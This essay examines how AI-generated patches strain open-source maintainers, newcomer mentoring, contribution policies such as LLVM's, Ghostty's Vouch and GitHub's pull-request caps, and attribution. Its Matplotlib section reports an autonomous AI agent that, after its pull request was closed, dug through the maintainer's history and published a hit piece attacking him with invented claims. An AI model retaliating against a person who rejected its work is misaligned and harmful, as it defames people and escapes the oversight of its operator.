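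In March 2026, Django contributor Tim Schilling wrote, in a passage that Willison quoted, that people who don't understand the ticket, their own solution or the feedback on it are hurting Django by using an LLM. Reviewers find it demoralizing, he added, "to communicate with a facade of a human". *Give Django your time and money, not your tokens* (julian, 2026) reproduces a longer extract, in which Schilling explains that Django's contributors want to help newcomers become regulars. Before LLMs, newcomers could communicate only what they understood, so a reviewer could tell whether the help was working. Now a fluent answer may come from a model, and the reviewer can't tell whether the newcomer has learned anything.

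Afroz and colleagues found the same complaint on a mailing list for open-source mentors. One mentor used to enjoy reviewing first pull requests, even with their mistakes, because they were a genuine effort to learn, but said it now felt like "doing free work for robots to validate their code". Another wrote that they could once see from a patch what had confused its author and which design decisions had been hard, but "now these gaps are smeared by LLM".

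A beginner's mistakes are useful to a mentor. If the leap-year fix treats every fourth year as a leap year, the reviewer knows that the beginner has forgotten the exception for century years and can explain the rule. A model will probably get the rule right, which improves the patch but gives the mentor less to teach from. The quotations come from 13 discussion threads and don't measure how many mentors feel this way. But some had apparently done more than complain, since according to one message several groups within Python were taking the year off because of burnout.

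Direct reciprocity can fail too. Geerling (2026), in *AI is destroying Open Source, and it's not even good yet*, quotes Stenberg's complaint that people sending AI-made security reports to curl would argue at length for their own finding but "rarely actively contribute to actually improve curl". They seldom wrote a fix or worked with the team afterwards. Curl was still paying for vulnerabilities then, which presumably led many of them to think they owed the project only the report.

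None of this makes AI use itself a failure to give back. A contributor's struggle with the code helped maintainers because it usually led to understanding, and a person can reach that understanding with a model's help. In *Contributing with AI*, a Django volunteer describes working on an issue, open for 12 years, with how the framework processes style and script files. The volunteer researched the old tickets and used AI for the unfamiliar parts. They could have solved the problem by hand but wouldn't have had the energy to do so unpaid, so the project would have gone without the contribution.

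Maintainers can also fail contributors by answering a careful patch with automated comments. Django turned off automated reviews in its repository, more for practical reasons than out of courtesy. According to *(Disabled) Automated reviews in the Django repo*, the comments added noise and often missed the project's conventions and history. Contributors may still use LLMs on their own machines to explore ideas or draft changes.

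### Reviewers' time as a commons

Baltes and colleagues, who collected developers' complaints about slop, interpret the problem as a tragedy of the commons. In the textbook example, herders who share a pasture each get the full value of an extra cow but bear only a small part of the damage to the grass, so they keep adding cows until the grass is gone. In open source, the shared resource is reviewers' time. The sender of a patch gets a finished task or a line on a CV, while maintainers spend time reviewing it and everyone else in the queue waits longer.

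The comparison needs a resource that people can use up. Maintainers' time qualifies, but source code doesn't, because downloading it leaves just as much for everyone else. The comparison also assumes that senders pursue their own gain in ways that harm others. That describes someone who submits a dozen patches and ignores the comments, but not someone who sincerely believes a generated patch is a favour and might stop after learning how much of a maintainer's time it takes.

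A repository also differs from a common pasture in that its maintainers can restrict access. They usually leave it open because some newcomers turn out to be valuable. Overuse is therefore likely to lead to restricted access rather than a depleted resource.

### A model of open source without readers

*Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026) focuses on what users give back. In its model, a developer pays to build a program before knowing how good it will be. The developer then decides whether to share it as open source, which adds a fixed cost for packaging, documentation and upkeep. Each user brings the developer a small reward, which may be money, reputation, a job offer or appreciation. Sharing is worthwhile if these rewards cover the added cost.

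Users choose a program and then decide whether to work with it directly or through an AI agent. In the main version of the model, only direct users reward the developer:

reward per user = *r* × (1 − *v*)

Here *r* is the reward per user before AI and *v* is the share of users who go through an agent. If agents and direct use are equally productive, half of users choose agents. With the paper's preferred values, the share reaches 70% when agents are about a third more productive than direct use.

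AI makes it cheaper to build new programs out of existing ones, which encourages developers to start more of them. At first only developers use agents, so costs fall and rewards stay the same. Later, ordinary users switch as well and rewards fall. The paper's formulas and preferred values give these changes from a world without AI when 70% of use goes through agents:

| | Only developers use agents | Users switch too |
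|---|---|---|
| Programs started | +16% | −74% |
| Programs shared | no change | −70% |
| Average quality of shared programs | +5% | −5% |
| Benefit to users | +5% | −36% |

At this level of AI use, the cost of building a program falls by about 12%, while the reward per user falls by 70%. The number of shared programs also falls by 70%, because the total reward has to cover a fixed sharing cost for each one.

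Koren and colleagues then find that the reward could fall by only about 11% without reducing the number of programs that developers start. To stay within that limit, either people who use agents would have to contribute at least 84% as much as direct users do, or at least 84% of developers' rewards would have to come from sources that don't depend on how people use the software, such as foundation grants. They suggest a "Spotify for open source", in which AI companies share subscription income with maintainers according to usage.

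Some evidence suggests that people do switch. Besides Tailwind's lost revenue, the paper cites a 2024 study of Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues. Access to ChatGPT reduced activity there by about 25% within six months, compared with similar sites whose users had limited access to ChatGPT. Answering a stranger's question is a good example of generalised reciprocity, so the decline is a loss, although it also means less unpaid work for the people who used to answer.

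The percentages in the table are less reliable. Koren and colleagues found no direct estimate of how readily users swap one open-source package for another, so they used a figure from research on American video games between 1994 and 2002. The results also depend heavily on the assumption that AI doesn't change how much work it takes to share a program. If agents also cut the work of packaging, documentation and upkeep by 70%, the same formulas would give as many shared programs as before AI. Their average quality would be about a third lower, but the convenience of agents would offset that, leaving users as well off as before.

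Vercel's agents reproduce and fix bugs, which suggests that some maintenance now takes less work, but reviewing unwanted pull requests adds to it. The model doesn't include these reviews, since each program has a single developer and no outside contributors, but a maintainer could count the extra work as part of the cost of sharing. In the model, a 25% increase in that cost would reduce the number of shared programs by 20%. This is about as close as the model comes to the unnamed maintainer's complaint. The paper mentions slop only as a parallel to its prediction that developers will start more programs that nobody else ever uses, which is a different problem from bad patches sent to other people's projects.

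Julien Danjou, who has worked on open source for over 20 years, thinks the economists missed developers who write software because they want to. He writes approvingly in *Open Source Is Getting Used to Death* that ego motivated a lot of open-source work. People were proud of what they had built and liked hearing that it was good. He cites Michael Still, who maintained the image software pngtools for 25 years and couldn't really say what he got out of it apart from "the occasional dopamine hit".

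This criticism is partly unfair, because the model counts reputation and appreciation as rewards, and Danjou thinks AI is eroding those too. But the model leaves out satisfaction that doesn't depend on other people. In *Open Source After the Extraction*, Danjou describes both motives in his own work. He started awesome, a program for arranging windows on a screen, in 2007 because he wanted a better one for himself. He kept maintaining it because people used it, reported bugs and sent patches.

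Private satisfaction doesn't depend on whether users use the software through an agent, so it could count towards the 84% of rewards that would keep developers starting programs. It may well be enough to get a project started, but Danjou's experience suggests that it isn't enough for years of upkeep.

### Did anyone owe anything?

Permissive licences such as Tailwind's never required users to give anything back, so open source does not rest on reciprocity if reciprocity means a legal duty. But the unnamed maintainer conceded that AI companies had violated no licence, and people can depend on an unwritten norm. The same argument also favours maintainers, since no licence obliges them to review a patch.

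Maintainers who want an enforceable return can choose a copyleft licence. Danjou reports that some projects are also trying out clauses, not yet tested in court, that forbid using their code to train AI. Such a clause might stop AI companies from training on the code, but it wouldn't make them give anything back.

Another objection to blaming AI for weaker reciprocity is that companies took from open source without giving back long before LLMs. *Open Source Is Getting Used to Death* accepts this history. It cites Nadia Eghbal's 2020 book *Working in Public*, which found that consumers of open source already outnumbered contributors by thousands to one, and recalls the cloud companies that sold other people's open-source programs as online services. Danjou answers that maintainers at least knew who these companies were, so maintainers could negotiate, change their software's licence or build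 a competing service, whereas a developer who gets working code from Claude may not know there is anyone to repay.

That is true of the developer, but AI companies are no harder to find than cloud companies were. Koren and colleagues also point out that coding assistants already identify the packages they import, so it would be possible to work out whom to pay for those packages. Tracing code that a model reproduces from its training is much harder.

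Open source grew for decades while almost all its users contributed nothing, so it evidently needs reciprocity from only a small minority. AI does serious harm if it changes how that minority behaves, for example if people who used to write good bug reports now ask a model for a workaround. The history of free-riding has little bearing on the complaint about review, because a company that only downloads the calendar library doesn't take up the maintainer's time the way a stranger submitting a generated patch does.

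Some open-source developers want no return and count it as a success when models learn from their code, as one commenter did in the Hacker News thread about Tailwind. In Koren and colleagues' model, agent users would reward such developers as much as direct users do, so AI would lead them to start more programs and raise the average quality of those they shared. Danjou clearly doesn't feel that way, and how much this weakens the paper's forecast depends on how many maintainers do.

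### The Matplotlib case

In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh refused a patch that seems to have had no person meaningfully behind it. Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, a Python charting library downloaded about 130 million times a month. As he recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the project was already struggling with poor AI-made contributions. Its policy required a person who could demonstrate an understanding of any new code.

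An AI agent using the name MJ Rathbun opened a pull request meant to make the library slightly faster. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people set up an agent on their own computer and leave it to act online. Willison noted that the patch addressed an issue labeled "Good first issue". Shambaugh closed the pull request, a step he considered routine.

The agent then searched through his past contributions and published a blog post attacking him by name. In it, the agent attributed the refusal to prejudice, insecurity and a wish to protect his "little fiefdom", and presented invented details as fact. It also called on projects to judge code on its merits, whether a human or an AI had written it. The agent later posted an apology and kept sending pull requests to other projects.

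In a second post, Shambaugh explained why the issue had been off limits. He had found the possible improvement himself, measured it and described the solution, which took him longer than making the change would have. He did this so that a new programmer could learn how to contribute through a small task with a real result and help from maintainers. He wrote that this effort is "wasted on ephemeral AI agents". He estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent.

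Shambaugh had given up some of his own time to make the issue a lesson, and the patch would have been a by-product. Even a perfect patch from an agent would have used up the lesson without teaching anyone, so the demand to judge the code on its merits leaves out the issue's main purpose. This reason for refusing applies only to tasks that a project has set aside for learners. For an ordinary bug, Matplotlib would have had to rely on its general policy, which exists to reduce the burden on volunteers.

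The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile and machine-dependent to be worth making. A commenter named John objected that a beginner who took on the same issue would also have had their patch rejected and been annoyed. He thought Shambaugh could have avoided the affair by rejecting the patch for its performance rather than its author. John is right that a beginner would have been disappointed, but as another commenter replied, a beginner can learn from feedback on a failed patch, so the maintainers' time would have achieved something.

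Whether anyone could have learned from a review of the agent's patch depends on its operator. Shambaugh reported in a later post that the operator came forward anonymously six days after the attack and described the agent as a social experiment. The operator claimed not to have ordered the attack or read it beforehand, and usually sent the agent only five to ten words at a time. When the agent mentioned a comment on one of its pull requests, a typical reply was "you respond, dont ask me". Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent had acted on its own, a 20% chance that the operator had directed the attack, and a 5% chance that a person had been pretending to be an AI.

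Rathbun's operator had arranged not to be involved, so if the operator's account is accurate, no human would have read a careful review. This differs from ordinary work with AI. ezyang, who submits and reviews LLM-assisted code for the AI library PyTorch, argues in *Code review as human alignment, in the era of LLMs* (2025) that review within a team should now serve mainly to align the people involved. On that view, comments on generated code are still worthwhile if the person who prompted the model works differently next time.

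The agent could have saved the feedback in its files, which, according to its settings file, were its only memory between sessions. That might have improved its later patches, but it wouldn't have given Matplotlib another person to share the reviewing. Shambaugh wrote a considered reply on the pull request, mostly for future agents that might read the page. This resembles generalised reciprocity, except that the people who run the agents are the most likely to benefit.

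A reviewer in this position owes the sender very little. A short reason for closing the pull request is still useful, because an operator may eventually read it and other contributors can see the rule. Matplotlib's users have a better claim on the maintainers' attention, since a real fault affects them no matter who finds it. If the agent had reported a serious bug, the maintainers would have had good reason to confirm it and fix it themselves, which they could have done without reviewing the agent's patch.

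## Volunteer contribution under new limits on outsiders

Shambaugh set aside the easy Matplotlib issue for a beginner because a volunteer project usually has to find its next maintainers among its own users. Maintainers change jobs, lose interest or burn out, and few projects can afford to hire a replacement. In 2026 many projects protected their current maintainers by making it harder for strangers to send code, including some who might have become maintainers themselves.

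### From user to maintainer

Researchers picture the usual route into a project as a move inward through the layers of an onion. In the version that Afroz and colleagues summarise, people start as passive users, become active ones, then send patches, and a few become core developers. Someone who has used the calendar library for a year might report the leap-year bug and later send a fix. If the review goes well, they fix something else. After a dozen patches, the maintainer lets them review other people's, and eventually gives them write access. Most people drop out before then, so a project needs many first patches to gain one maintainer.

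Many projects label simple tasks "good first issue" to make the first patch easier. In *A Longitudinal Analysis of Good First Issue Practices and Newcomer Pull Requests*, Hoshikawa, Tanaka and colleagues (2026) examined 37 very popular software projects on GitHub between July 2021 and June 2025. Thirty of them used such labels, on fewer than 1% of issues. People sending their first pull request to a project took up about 27% of the labelled issues.

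The chance of gaining a colleague changes the arithmetic of review. The earlier calculation valued a review at *p* × *b* − *c*, the time a patch is likely to save minus the time it takes to check. For a newcomer's patch there is something to add:

value of reviewing a newcomer = *p* × *b* − *c* + *q* × *f*

Here *q* is the chance that the newcomer becomes a regular, and *f* is the number of minutes of work a regular saves the maintainers. If one newcomer in 50 stays and saves them 100 hours, *q* × *f* is 120 minutes, so a half-hour review is worthwhile even if the patch is useless. If AI then brings in five times as many first patches but no more newcomers who will stay, the chance falls to one in 250 and *q* × *f* to 24 minutes, so reviewing a useless patch loses six minutes on average. These numbers are invented too, but they show how a project can stop wanting newcomers' patches even when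 as many promising newcomers are sending them as before.

Robles and German describe the same change but give no numbers. They say even a weak patch used to suggest its author was worth teaching, but now it may not. The maintainers of Zig, a programming language, ban all LLM help partly for this reason. They treat reviewing a first pull request as an investment in its author, and write that reviewing LLM-assisted work "does nothing to help them add new, confident, trustworthy contributors".

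A maintainer who closes a stranger's patch unread saves half an hour, but the project may lose someone who would have become a maintainer, and nobody will notice for years. Afroz and colleagues call this a "rigidity trap" because a project can look stable while its supply of future contributors dries up.

### The tldraw case

tldraw is a toolkit for adding an interactive whiteboard to a website. Its founder, Steve Ruiz, announced on 15 January 2026 that the project would soon begin to close all outsiders' pull requests automatically. Two days later, Ruiz (2026), in *Stay away from my trash!*, described what had led to this.

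At first the new pull requests looked good. They fixed reported issues and passed the tests, and the team merged some of them. Then Ruiz noticed that the senders almost always ignored the project's template, and that some abandoned large pieces of work because they never signed the form that lets tldraw use their code. Their accounts showed dozens of pull requests to dozens of other projects. Once or twice he began repairing one of these patches with Claude, but thought it would have been easier to generate the whole thing himself.

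Later pull requests were tidier but fixed bugs that didn't exist. Each one linked to an issue on tldraw's own tracker, and Ruiz found that he had created those issues himself. He had written a command that let him type a rough note whenever something annoyed him, which Claude would investigate and turn into a full report. In one note, he asked for something like the paint bucket in Google Docs, to copy the style of one shape onto another. The reports were usually sound when his notes were detailed enough, but if a note was too thin, Claude might invent a bug or propose a junk solution, and Ruiz would close the issue or rewrite it.

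Ruiz's notes had been just as rough before AI, but a ticket that read "fix bug in sidebar" did no harm because no outsider would write a serious patch for it. AI now made his notes look like careful bug reports, and outsiders gave them to their own agents. Nobody had first read the issues and decided whether they made sense, as Ruiz would have.

Ruiz writes code with AI and expects his team to do the same, but he questions why he would want a stranger to write code now that writing it is the easy part. He argued that if bad work also looks almost the same as good work, the value of outside contributions "is probably less than zero". He would rather limit the community's role to "reporting, discussion, perspective, and care".

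Ruiz's best example comes from when he was starting out in open source. He sent new arrowheads to Excalidraw, another drawing tool, and the maintainers closed his pull request the next day because he hadn't first discussed the idea in an issue. He then read up on the history of the problem and worked with them on how users should choose an arrowhead, and they merged a second version. Ruiz thinks AI would have made his prototypes easier to make and the final code almost trivial to write, but the discussion would still have needed someone who cared.

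### Is outside code worth less than nothing?

Ruiz is often right if we consider only the value of the patch, since a maintainer with a good AI can lose time reviewing even a sound fix. His argument is weaker for patches the maintainer couldn't easily generate, such as the tested fix de Icaza offered Godot.

The nonsense patches are weaker evidence than they seem, because Ruiz had published unchecked issues and strangers assumed they were valid, as he admits. Keeping his rough notes in a private list would have prevented those patches, but not the earlier wave of pull requests from people who had agents attempt real issues without knowing the codebase.

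His confidence in reports and discussion is also questionable, since AI writes those just as easily. Robles and German found that NumPy, Matplotlib and several other projects accept AI-written code if the sender discloses it but forbid AI-written bug reports. Tests can often separate working code from broken code, but a report of an imaginary bug looks like any other until someone tries to reproduce it. An issue or a patch is valuable if the person sending it has run into the problem and can answer questions about it, so asking for issues instead of code doesn't by itself keep slop out.

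The argument also leaves out succession. tldraw can manage without volunteers because it is a company with a paid team. It also isn't strictly open source, since anyone using the toolkit in a finished product needs a licence key, according to tldraw's README. If an engineer leaves, the company can hire another, which the calendar library can't do.

Fred Schott, who created the web framework Astro, has a newer project, Flue, that closes every outside pull request and turns it into an issue or a discussion. The team's own agents then write the code. Schott told Latent Space, which published MacManus's article on such projects, that this approach has a problem. If the group keeps narrowing, he said, "you and I go on vacation — what happens?" MacManus suggests that people could earn trust through discussion instead. The case of Ruiz's arrowheads partly supports this, because the discussion is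 what won over the Excalidraw maintainers. But a maintainer also has to judge code and repair it when it breaks, and people can't show they are good at this by discussing features.

Ruiz presented the closure as the best option until GitHub offered better controls. GitHub began offering them the following month, but he reaffirmed the policy about five months after announcing it, citing security and new ways of coding among his reasons. The policy was still in the README in August. By then it seemed to rest on his argument about the value of outside code.

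Two other projects closed for a different reason, security, so even a perfect slop detector wouldn't lead them to reopen. *From Policy Documents to Closing the Gate* (Shigeoka, 2026) reports that the web browser Ladybird, which had more than 1,200 contributors, stopped taking public pull requests on 5 June. Its founder, Andreas Kling, wrote that a substantial patch no longer implies good faith, and that an attacker needs only one well-disguised flaw in a browser. Documenso's *Why We're Pausing External Pull Requests* (2026) attributes a similar decision on 18 June to worsening attacks on the software supply chain.

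Since January, OpenAI has accepted outside code for its coding tool Codex only by invitation. Paid company staff work on both Codex and tldraw, and Ladybird is a nonprofit with large donors. Projects like these can most easily do without volunteers, so their experience is a poor guide to what would happen to a project run by two people in their spare time.

### Origin, understanding and reputation

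Most projects still take code from strangers but have become more selective. Their rules restrict contributions based on where the code came from, whether the sender understands it, who the sender is, or how much they have already sent.

Rules about whether AI wrote a contribution are the easiest to state. Robles and German studied the policies of 209 projects and found that 42 prohibit AI-written contributions. Of these, 34 cite the burden on maintainers, 33 code quality and 24 copyright, while only 14 mention that contributors should be learning something. The projects came from two lists, one of them compiled by a volunteer who collects such policies and leans towards strict ones, so bans are probably less common in open source as a whole.

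Godot's *Contribution policy 2026* bans contributors from using AI to write substantial code, because the maintainers want their reviews to teach newcomers who may become reviewers themselves. Contributors may still use AI for small chores such as completing a line. Anyone with three or fewer merged pull requests needs permission before sending a new feature or a major reorganisation of the code. Newcomers are supposed to start with bug fixes and documentation.

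The best-known ban of the year instead concerns what a site will host. In July, members of the nonprofit code-hosting site Codeberg voted 358 to 144 to prohibit "vibe-coded projects". Codeberg's *Protecting our FLOSS commons from LLMs* explains that a project with an active community is unlikely to get into trouble for accepting some LLM-generated pull requests. People who send such pull requests to projects that forbid them may no longer be welcome, but each project still decides what to forbid. In August, *ToS changes and LLMs* (2026) announced that SourceHut, a smaller host, would change its terms too.

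The programmer Armin Ronacher objected that he couldn't say what percentage of his recent work he had written himself. A reviewer knows even less about how a stranger's patch was written. Codeberg's own announcement mentions people who were accused of using an LLM after doing careful work by hand. Established contributors can answer such an accusation by pointing to years of earlier patches, which beginners don't have.

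LLVM, a collection of tools for building compilers, lets contributors use any tool they like if they understand the result. Under its *AI Tool Use Policy*, they must review everything an LLM wrote before asking anyone else to review it, and be able to answer questions about it. The maintainers adopted the rule after a rise in "nuisance contributions" during 2025, according to LLVM's *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions*. They call a contribution "extractive" if reviewing it takes more effort than the contribution is worth to the project. When a pull request appears to break the policy, a maintainer spends seconds pasting in a standard request for the sender to justify it.

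The policy also forbids everyone, including experienced contributors, to use AI on a good first issue, because automating the fix wastes a chance to learn. The maintainers advise beginners to start with changes small enough to understand fully, and an automatic greeting appears on each newcomer's pull request. Of all these rules, LLVM's selects most directly for what a future maintainer needs. But it takes a lot of work to apply, because a reviewer has to read the patch to think of a good question. The sender can also pass the question to a model.

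Ghostty, a terminal program, has moved from requiring contributors to understand their changes to requiring that someone vouch for them. According to Shigeoka, its maintainers first required contributors to disclose AI use in August 2025 and published a fuller policy in January 2026. That policy, which *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* reproduces, tells people not to contribute if they can't explain their changes without an AI's help. In February, Ghostty's creator, Mitchell Hashimoto, introduced a system called Vouch. Willison (2026) quotes his summary: "Unvouched users can't contribute to your projects." An existing contributor can vouch for a newcomer in an issue or discussion, or denounce a bad one, which effectively blocks them.

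Ghostty still enforced Vouch in June, when Shigeoka described it. Hashimoto (2026) had announced in April, in *Ghostty Is Leaving GitHub*, that the project would move to another host. The list of approved people is a text file in the repository, so it would survive the move, but the scripts that enforce it run on GitHub's servers.

Vouching at least gives newcomers a way to contribute. When the note-taking app Joplin ran short of reviewers, its maintainers decided to close new contributors' pull requests without review and accept code only from long-term contributors. In the replies to Joplin's *Pull requests from new contributors are temporarily paused*, someone who had contributed for a year asked whether they still qualified.

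A contributor's good reputation can also be misleading. Kling's worry about Ladybird recalls the 2024 attack on the compression software xz utils, in which someone earned the maintainers' trust over time and then abused it. A rule that admits people with a good record would have admitted that attacker.

Robles and German found that only 17 of 209 written policies treat new and regular contributors differently. Six of the 17 reserve good first issues for beginners, as LLVM and Firefox do. Five, including Ghostty's, let maintainers exempt people they trust from the AI rules.

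### Quantity, and GitHub's controls

A project can also limit how much each stranger sends, whatever the code's origin. GitHub added tools for this in stages during 2026.

GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* described the problem in February. The title refers to Usenet, an early discussion network where new students arrived each September and slowly learned the customs. In 1993 commercial internet providers began connecting their customers too, and newcomers arrived all year. On 13 February, according to Shigeoka, GitHub gave projects two new settings. One turns pull requests off completely and hides the existing ones. The other lets only people with write access open pull requests, and OpenAI soon used it for its Codex repository.

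Both settings block every outsider, good or bad. In the same post, GitHub acknowledged that restrictions can affect good-faith first-time contributors the most, and wrote that "walls don't build communities". In early May it announced finer controls, according to *GitHub adds moderation tools for open source maintainers* (Mitchell, 2026).

The main limit arrived on 17 June, when GitHub began letting each project cap the number of pull requests that a person without write access can have open at once. If the calendar library sets its cap at three, as DataFusion did, a stranger with three open pull requests can't open a fourth until one is merged or closed. Maintainers can also put trusted outsiders on a bypass list, which lifts the cap without giving them any other rights. GitHub explained that drafts don't count towards the cap, but pull requests opened by AI agents do. Since 6 August an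 organisation has been able to set one cap for all its repositories, according to GitHub's *Set pull request limits at the organization level*.

GitHub's post quotes maintainers who liked the result. Nicholas Tindle of AutoGPT said he wanted to review pull requests again once he knew the sender hadn't just opened five or ten pieces of slop. Mike McQuaid of Homebrew, which installs software on Macs, had long received batches of near-identical pull requests from enthusiastic users, and AI had made them more common.

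A cap burdens beginners less than the other rules do, since someone with a single fix never reaches it. It also misses a lot of slop, because most of the 1,074 accounts behind the flagged pull requests that Raskin and colleagues studied had sent only one. A cap limits only how many pull requests a person has open at once, so they can send more as maintainers close the earlier ones. If maintainers close bad patches in six hours, roughly the median in that study, someone with a cap of three can still send 12 a day. The cap therefore protects maintainers less when they close pull requests quickly.

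A cap in one project also doesn't stop anybody from sending a single patch to each of 500 projects, though GitHub says it is exploring ways to catch this. It is also developing caps on issues, another sign that reports, like code, can overwhelm a project. GitHub also plans to let people bypass the limits automatically if they have an old enough account, belong to the organisation or have already had a pull request merged. Those tests would save maintainers some work, but they all favour people who are already established.

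One developer suggested admitting anyone whom a maintainer has assigned to an issue, a test that a newcomer could pass. Visual Studio Magazine's *GitHub extends contribution controls from PRs to issues* (2026) reports that GitHub was willing to explore the idea. The maintainer would then judge whether the task is worth doing before anyone writes the code, the step that was missing at tldraw.

### What people in open source say they would adopt

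To find out which defences projects prefer, Afroz and colleagues interviewed 11 maintainers and drew 11 strategies from their answers. They then asked 229 people in open source how likely they were to adopt each one in their own projects. The table shows the share who answered "likely" or "very likely" and the researchers' estimate, based on the interviews, of the effort each strategy would take.

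| Strategy | Likely to adopt | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter automatic checks and tests | 73% | Low |
| Closing submissions with obvious warning signs unreviewed | 71% | Low |
| Checking that contributors understand their work | 67% | Medium |
| Requiring disclosure of AI use | 63% | Low |
| Asking for a plan or permission before review | 62% | Medium |
| Fitting the AI policy to the project's mission | 60% | Medium |
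| Flagging risky submissions, for instance by account age | 58% | Medium |
| Using AI reviewers as a first filter | 48% | High |
| Judging the contributor's intent before the code | 43% | High |
| Verified identity or endorsement by a trusted member | 39% | High |
| Sharing the sorting of submissions among more people | 34% | High |

Every low- or medium-effort strategy has majority support, but no high-effort strategy does, which is unsurprising given that respondents have no time to spare. This counts against vouching systems like Ghostty's, and even more against recruiting people to sort the queue, the only option that would give newcomers something to do besides writing code.

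The answers describe intentions, so they don't show how many projects have adopted any of the strategies or whether the strategies worked. Respondents came from the researchers' own contacts and from emails to maintainers and contributors of the 294 popular projects in their other analysis, so some may have no say over their project's rules. With 229 answers, the two-point gap between the top strategies is too small to rank them.

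None of the 11 strategies in the survey was to refuse all outside code, so Afroz and colleagues go beyond their results when they read them as a sign that communities are already closing themselves off. Stricter tests needn't exclude anyone either, since a beginner can see which test failed and try again. Closing flagged submissions unread is riskier, because the warning signs include sweeping rewrites and missing approval. An eager beginner can easily submit a sweeping rewrite without approval, as Ruiz did when he rewrote a whole text editor for fun and sent the result to its maintainers.

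The researchers would rather have projects ask contributors for small proofs of engagement, such as an explanation of why the change is necessary and which alternatives failed. A newcomer who has worked on the problem can explain this quickly, though the researchers concede that agents may learn to do so as well.

### Can AI teach the newcomers instead?

Some maintainers who have moved newcomers down the queue think the loss is smaller than it looks. Lamb wrote in October that he used to put new contributors first because DataFusion needed people to write code and teaching them was an investment in the community, but that agents now write more code than anyone can review. He also thinks open source is now a much less valuable place to learn, because AI tools explain things immediately while overworked maintainers take weeks. He is confident that motivated newcomers "will find a way" to build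 the record he now looks for.

Edward Yang, the PyTorch developer who blogs as ezyang, had reached a similar position by April. In *OSS code review, in the era of LLMs*, he advises maintainers to give each stranger one chance. If the idea is good and the patch needs only routine corrections, the maintainer should take it over and let an agent finish it. Otherwise, the maintainer should close it with a brief reason, and the stranger has to show commitment in a way that takes more effort before getting more attention. Yang acknowledges that this is hard on beginners, writing "I'm pulling up the ladder… but you also have stilts now". By stilts he means an AI agent that will answer any question about an unfamiliar project.

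How much AI helps people contribute depends on how they use it. *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026) cites a randomised study of developers learning an unfamiliar Python library, in which those who had AI assistance later scored lower on comprehension and debugging. That is discouraging, because maintainers need those skills. Someone who asks an AI to explain the code, as Yang suggests, may learn more than someone who has it write the patch. The paper advises beginners to work out their own approach before asking for generated code.

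Even a perfect AI tutor could only teach a newcomer the software. It couldn't help the existing maintainers get to know the newcomer, which they need to do before that person can become a maintainer. They used to find out over several rounds of review whether a newcomer listened to criticism and came back when something broke. Yang's shortcut has the same drawback, because the project gets its fix quickly but the newcomer and the maintainer hardly deal with each other.

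*From Conversation to Contribution* (2026) compared projects before and after they adopted AI. The average share of contributors who were active rose from 78.9% to 86.8%, but a small group still did most of the reviewing. AI seems to help people become peripheral contributors without bringing many more of them into the core group.

Lamb's stronger argument is about the regulars whose patches waited while he answered strangers. Regulars are much more likely than strangers to become maintainers. If neglect drives them away, a project that welcomes everyone may lose more future maintainers than one that makes newcomers wait. This argument justifies putting newcomers lower in the queue, but not closing their pull requests unread.

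### Have newcomers declined?

The best figures on newcomers end before the new limits began. Hoshikawa and colleagues found that the share of issues labelled as good first issues held at about 0.91% until the end of 2023, then averaged 0.63% from January 2024. Newcomers kept taking up about the same proportion of them. But projects merged 61.9% of the resulting pull requests in the year to June 2023 and only 42.2% in the year to June 2025. The study's breakdown by type of task implies that the number merged fell from roughly 180 to 100 a year, although newcomers submitted only slightly fewer.

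AI may have contributed. yt-dlp, a program for downloading videos, used the label much less after it added spam protection in August 2024. Godot did not use the label for 17 months, and during that time it changed its guidelines to reduce spam. Newcomers also wrote longer descriptions of their patches from January 2023, soon after ChatGPT appeared, but this did not improve their chances. On a mailing list that Afroz and colleagues read, a mentor complained of contributors "monopolizing the simplest 'good first issues'".

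Only seven of the 30 projects showed a clear downward trend in labelling, and two showed an upward one. The merge rate for newcomers' bug fixes fell from 83.5% to 45.9% over the same two years, but for new features it stayed at about 55%. Hoshikawa and colleagues didn't measure AI use and regard the link to AI as anecdotal.

No study seems to have compared newcomers before and after a project adopted a cap, a vouching rule or a ban. The claim that these limits deprive projects of future maintainers is therefore untested. A drop in first pull requests wouldn't confirm it, since the limits are meant to reduce careless ones. A better measure would be how many of each year's newcomers still contribute a year later. Nobody can count that before June 2027 for newcomers who arrived under GitHub's caps.

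## Attribution and the value of being credited

Some newcomers send a patch because they hope to stay involved, and others because they want their name on the project's list of contributors. The unnamed maintainer said open source depends partly on attribution. Programmers use that word to mean the notice a licence requires, the recognition that leads to jobs and funding, or the record of who is responsible for a change.

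Suppose a programmer called Ines wrote the calendar library's function for counting working days between two dates. The function is 60 lines long and uses the MIT licence. Another developer copies it into an invoicing program.

If the developer distributes the program, the licence requires it to include Ines's copyright line and the licence text. Companies often put these in a long file of notices that hardly anyone opens. The licence doesn't require thanks or a link, so Ines can be named in the file and get almost no recognition. Recognition comes from people who know what she made, such as an employer who sees her name on GitHub. The notice doesn't make her responsible for the invoices. If the function miscounts the days around Easter, the developer who copied it has to deal with the customers.

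The developer might instead ask a model for the function. If the model uses the same method but writes the code differently, the licence requires no notice, because copyright protects the way code is written and not the method. If the model reproduces Ines's 60 lines with one variable renamed, the developer should probably include her notice but doesn't know she exists. Many cases fall in between, and lawyers can argue about how much of her code has survived. In all of these cases, Ines gets no recognition and the developer is still responsible for the program.

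### Did training break any licences?

The January post argued that AI companies broke a social contract "without technically breaking licenses" when they trained their models. The claim that they broke no licences is less certain than it sounds. American copyright law allows some copying without permission as fair use, and a company whose training qualifies doesn't need the licence. If the training isn't fair use, the company has to meet the licence's conditions, and a training copy without Ines's notice might break them.

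The main lawsuit about code has not settled this. In 2022, anonymous programmers sued GitHub, its owner Microsoft, and OpenAI over the coding tools Copilot and Codex. Their complaint, as Judge Miller (2026) summarises it in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc*, gave examples of Copilot reproducing their code "essentially verbatim" without names, notices or licence terms.

The programmers sued for breach of contract and under section 1202(b) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids intentionally removing or altering information such as an author's name or a copyright notice. They did not sue for copyright infringement, as the digital-rights group EFF (2025) pointed out. In 2024 the trial judge, Jon Tigar, dismissed the section 1202(b) claim because the programmers hadn't shown Copilot producing an identical copy of any work, according to Law360's *GitHub, OpenAI Get Developers' Copyright Claim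 Tossed*.

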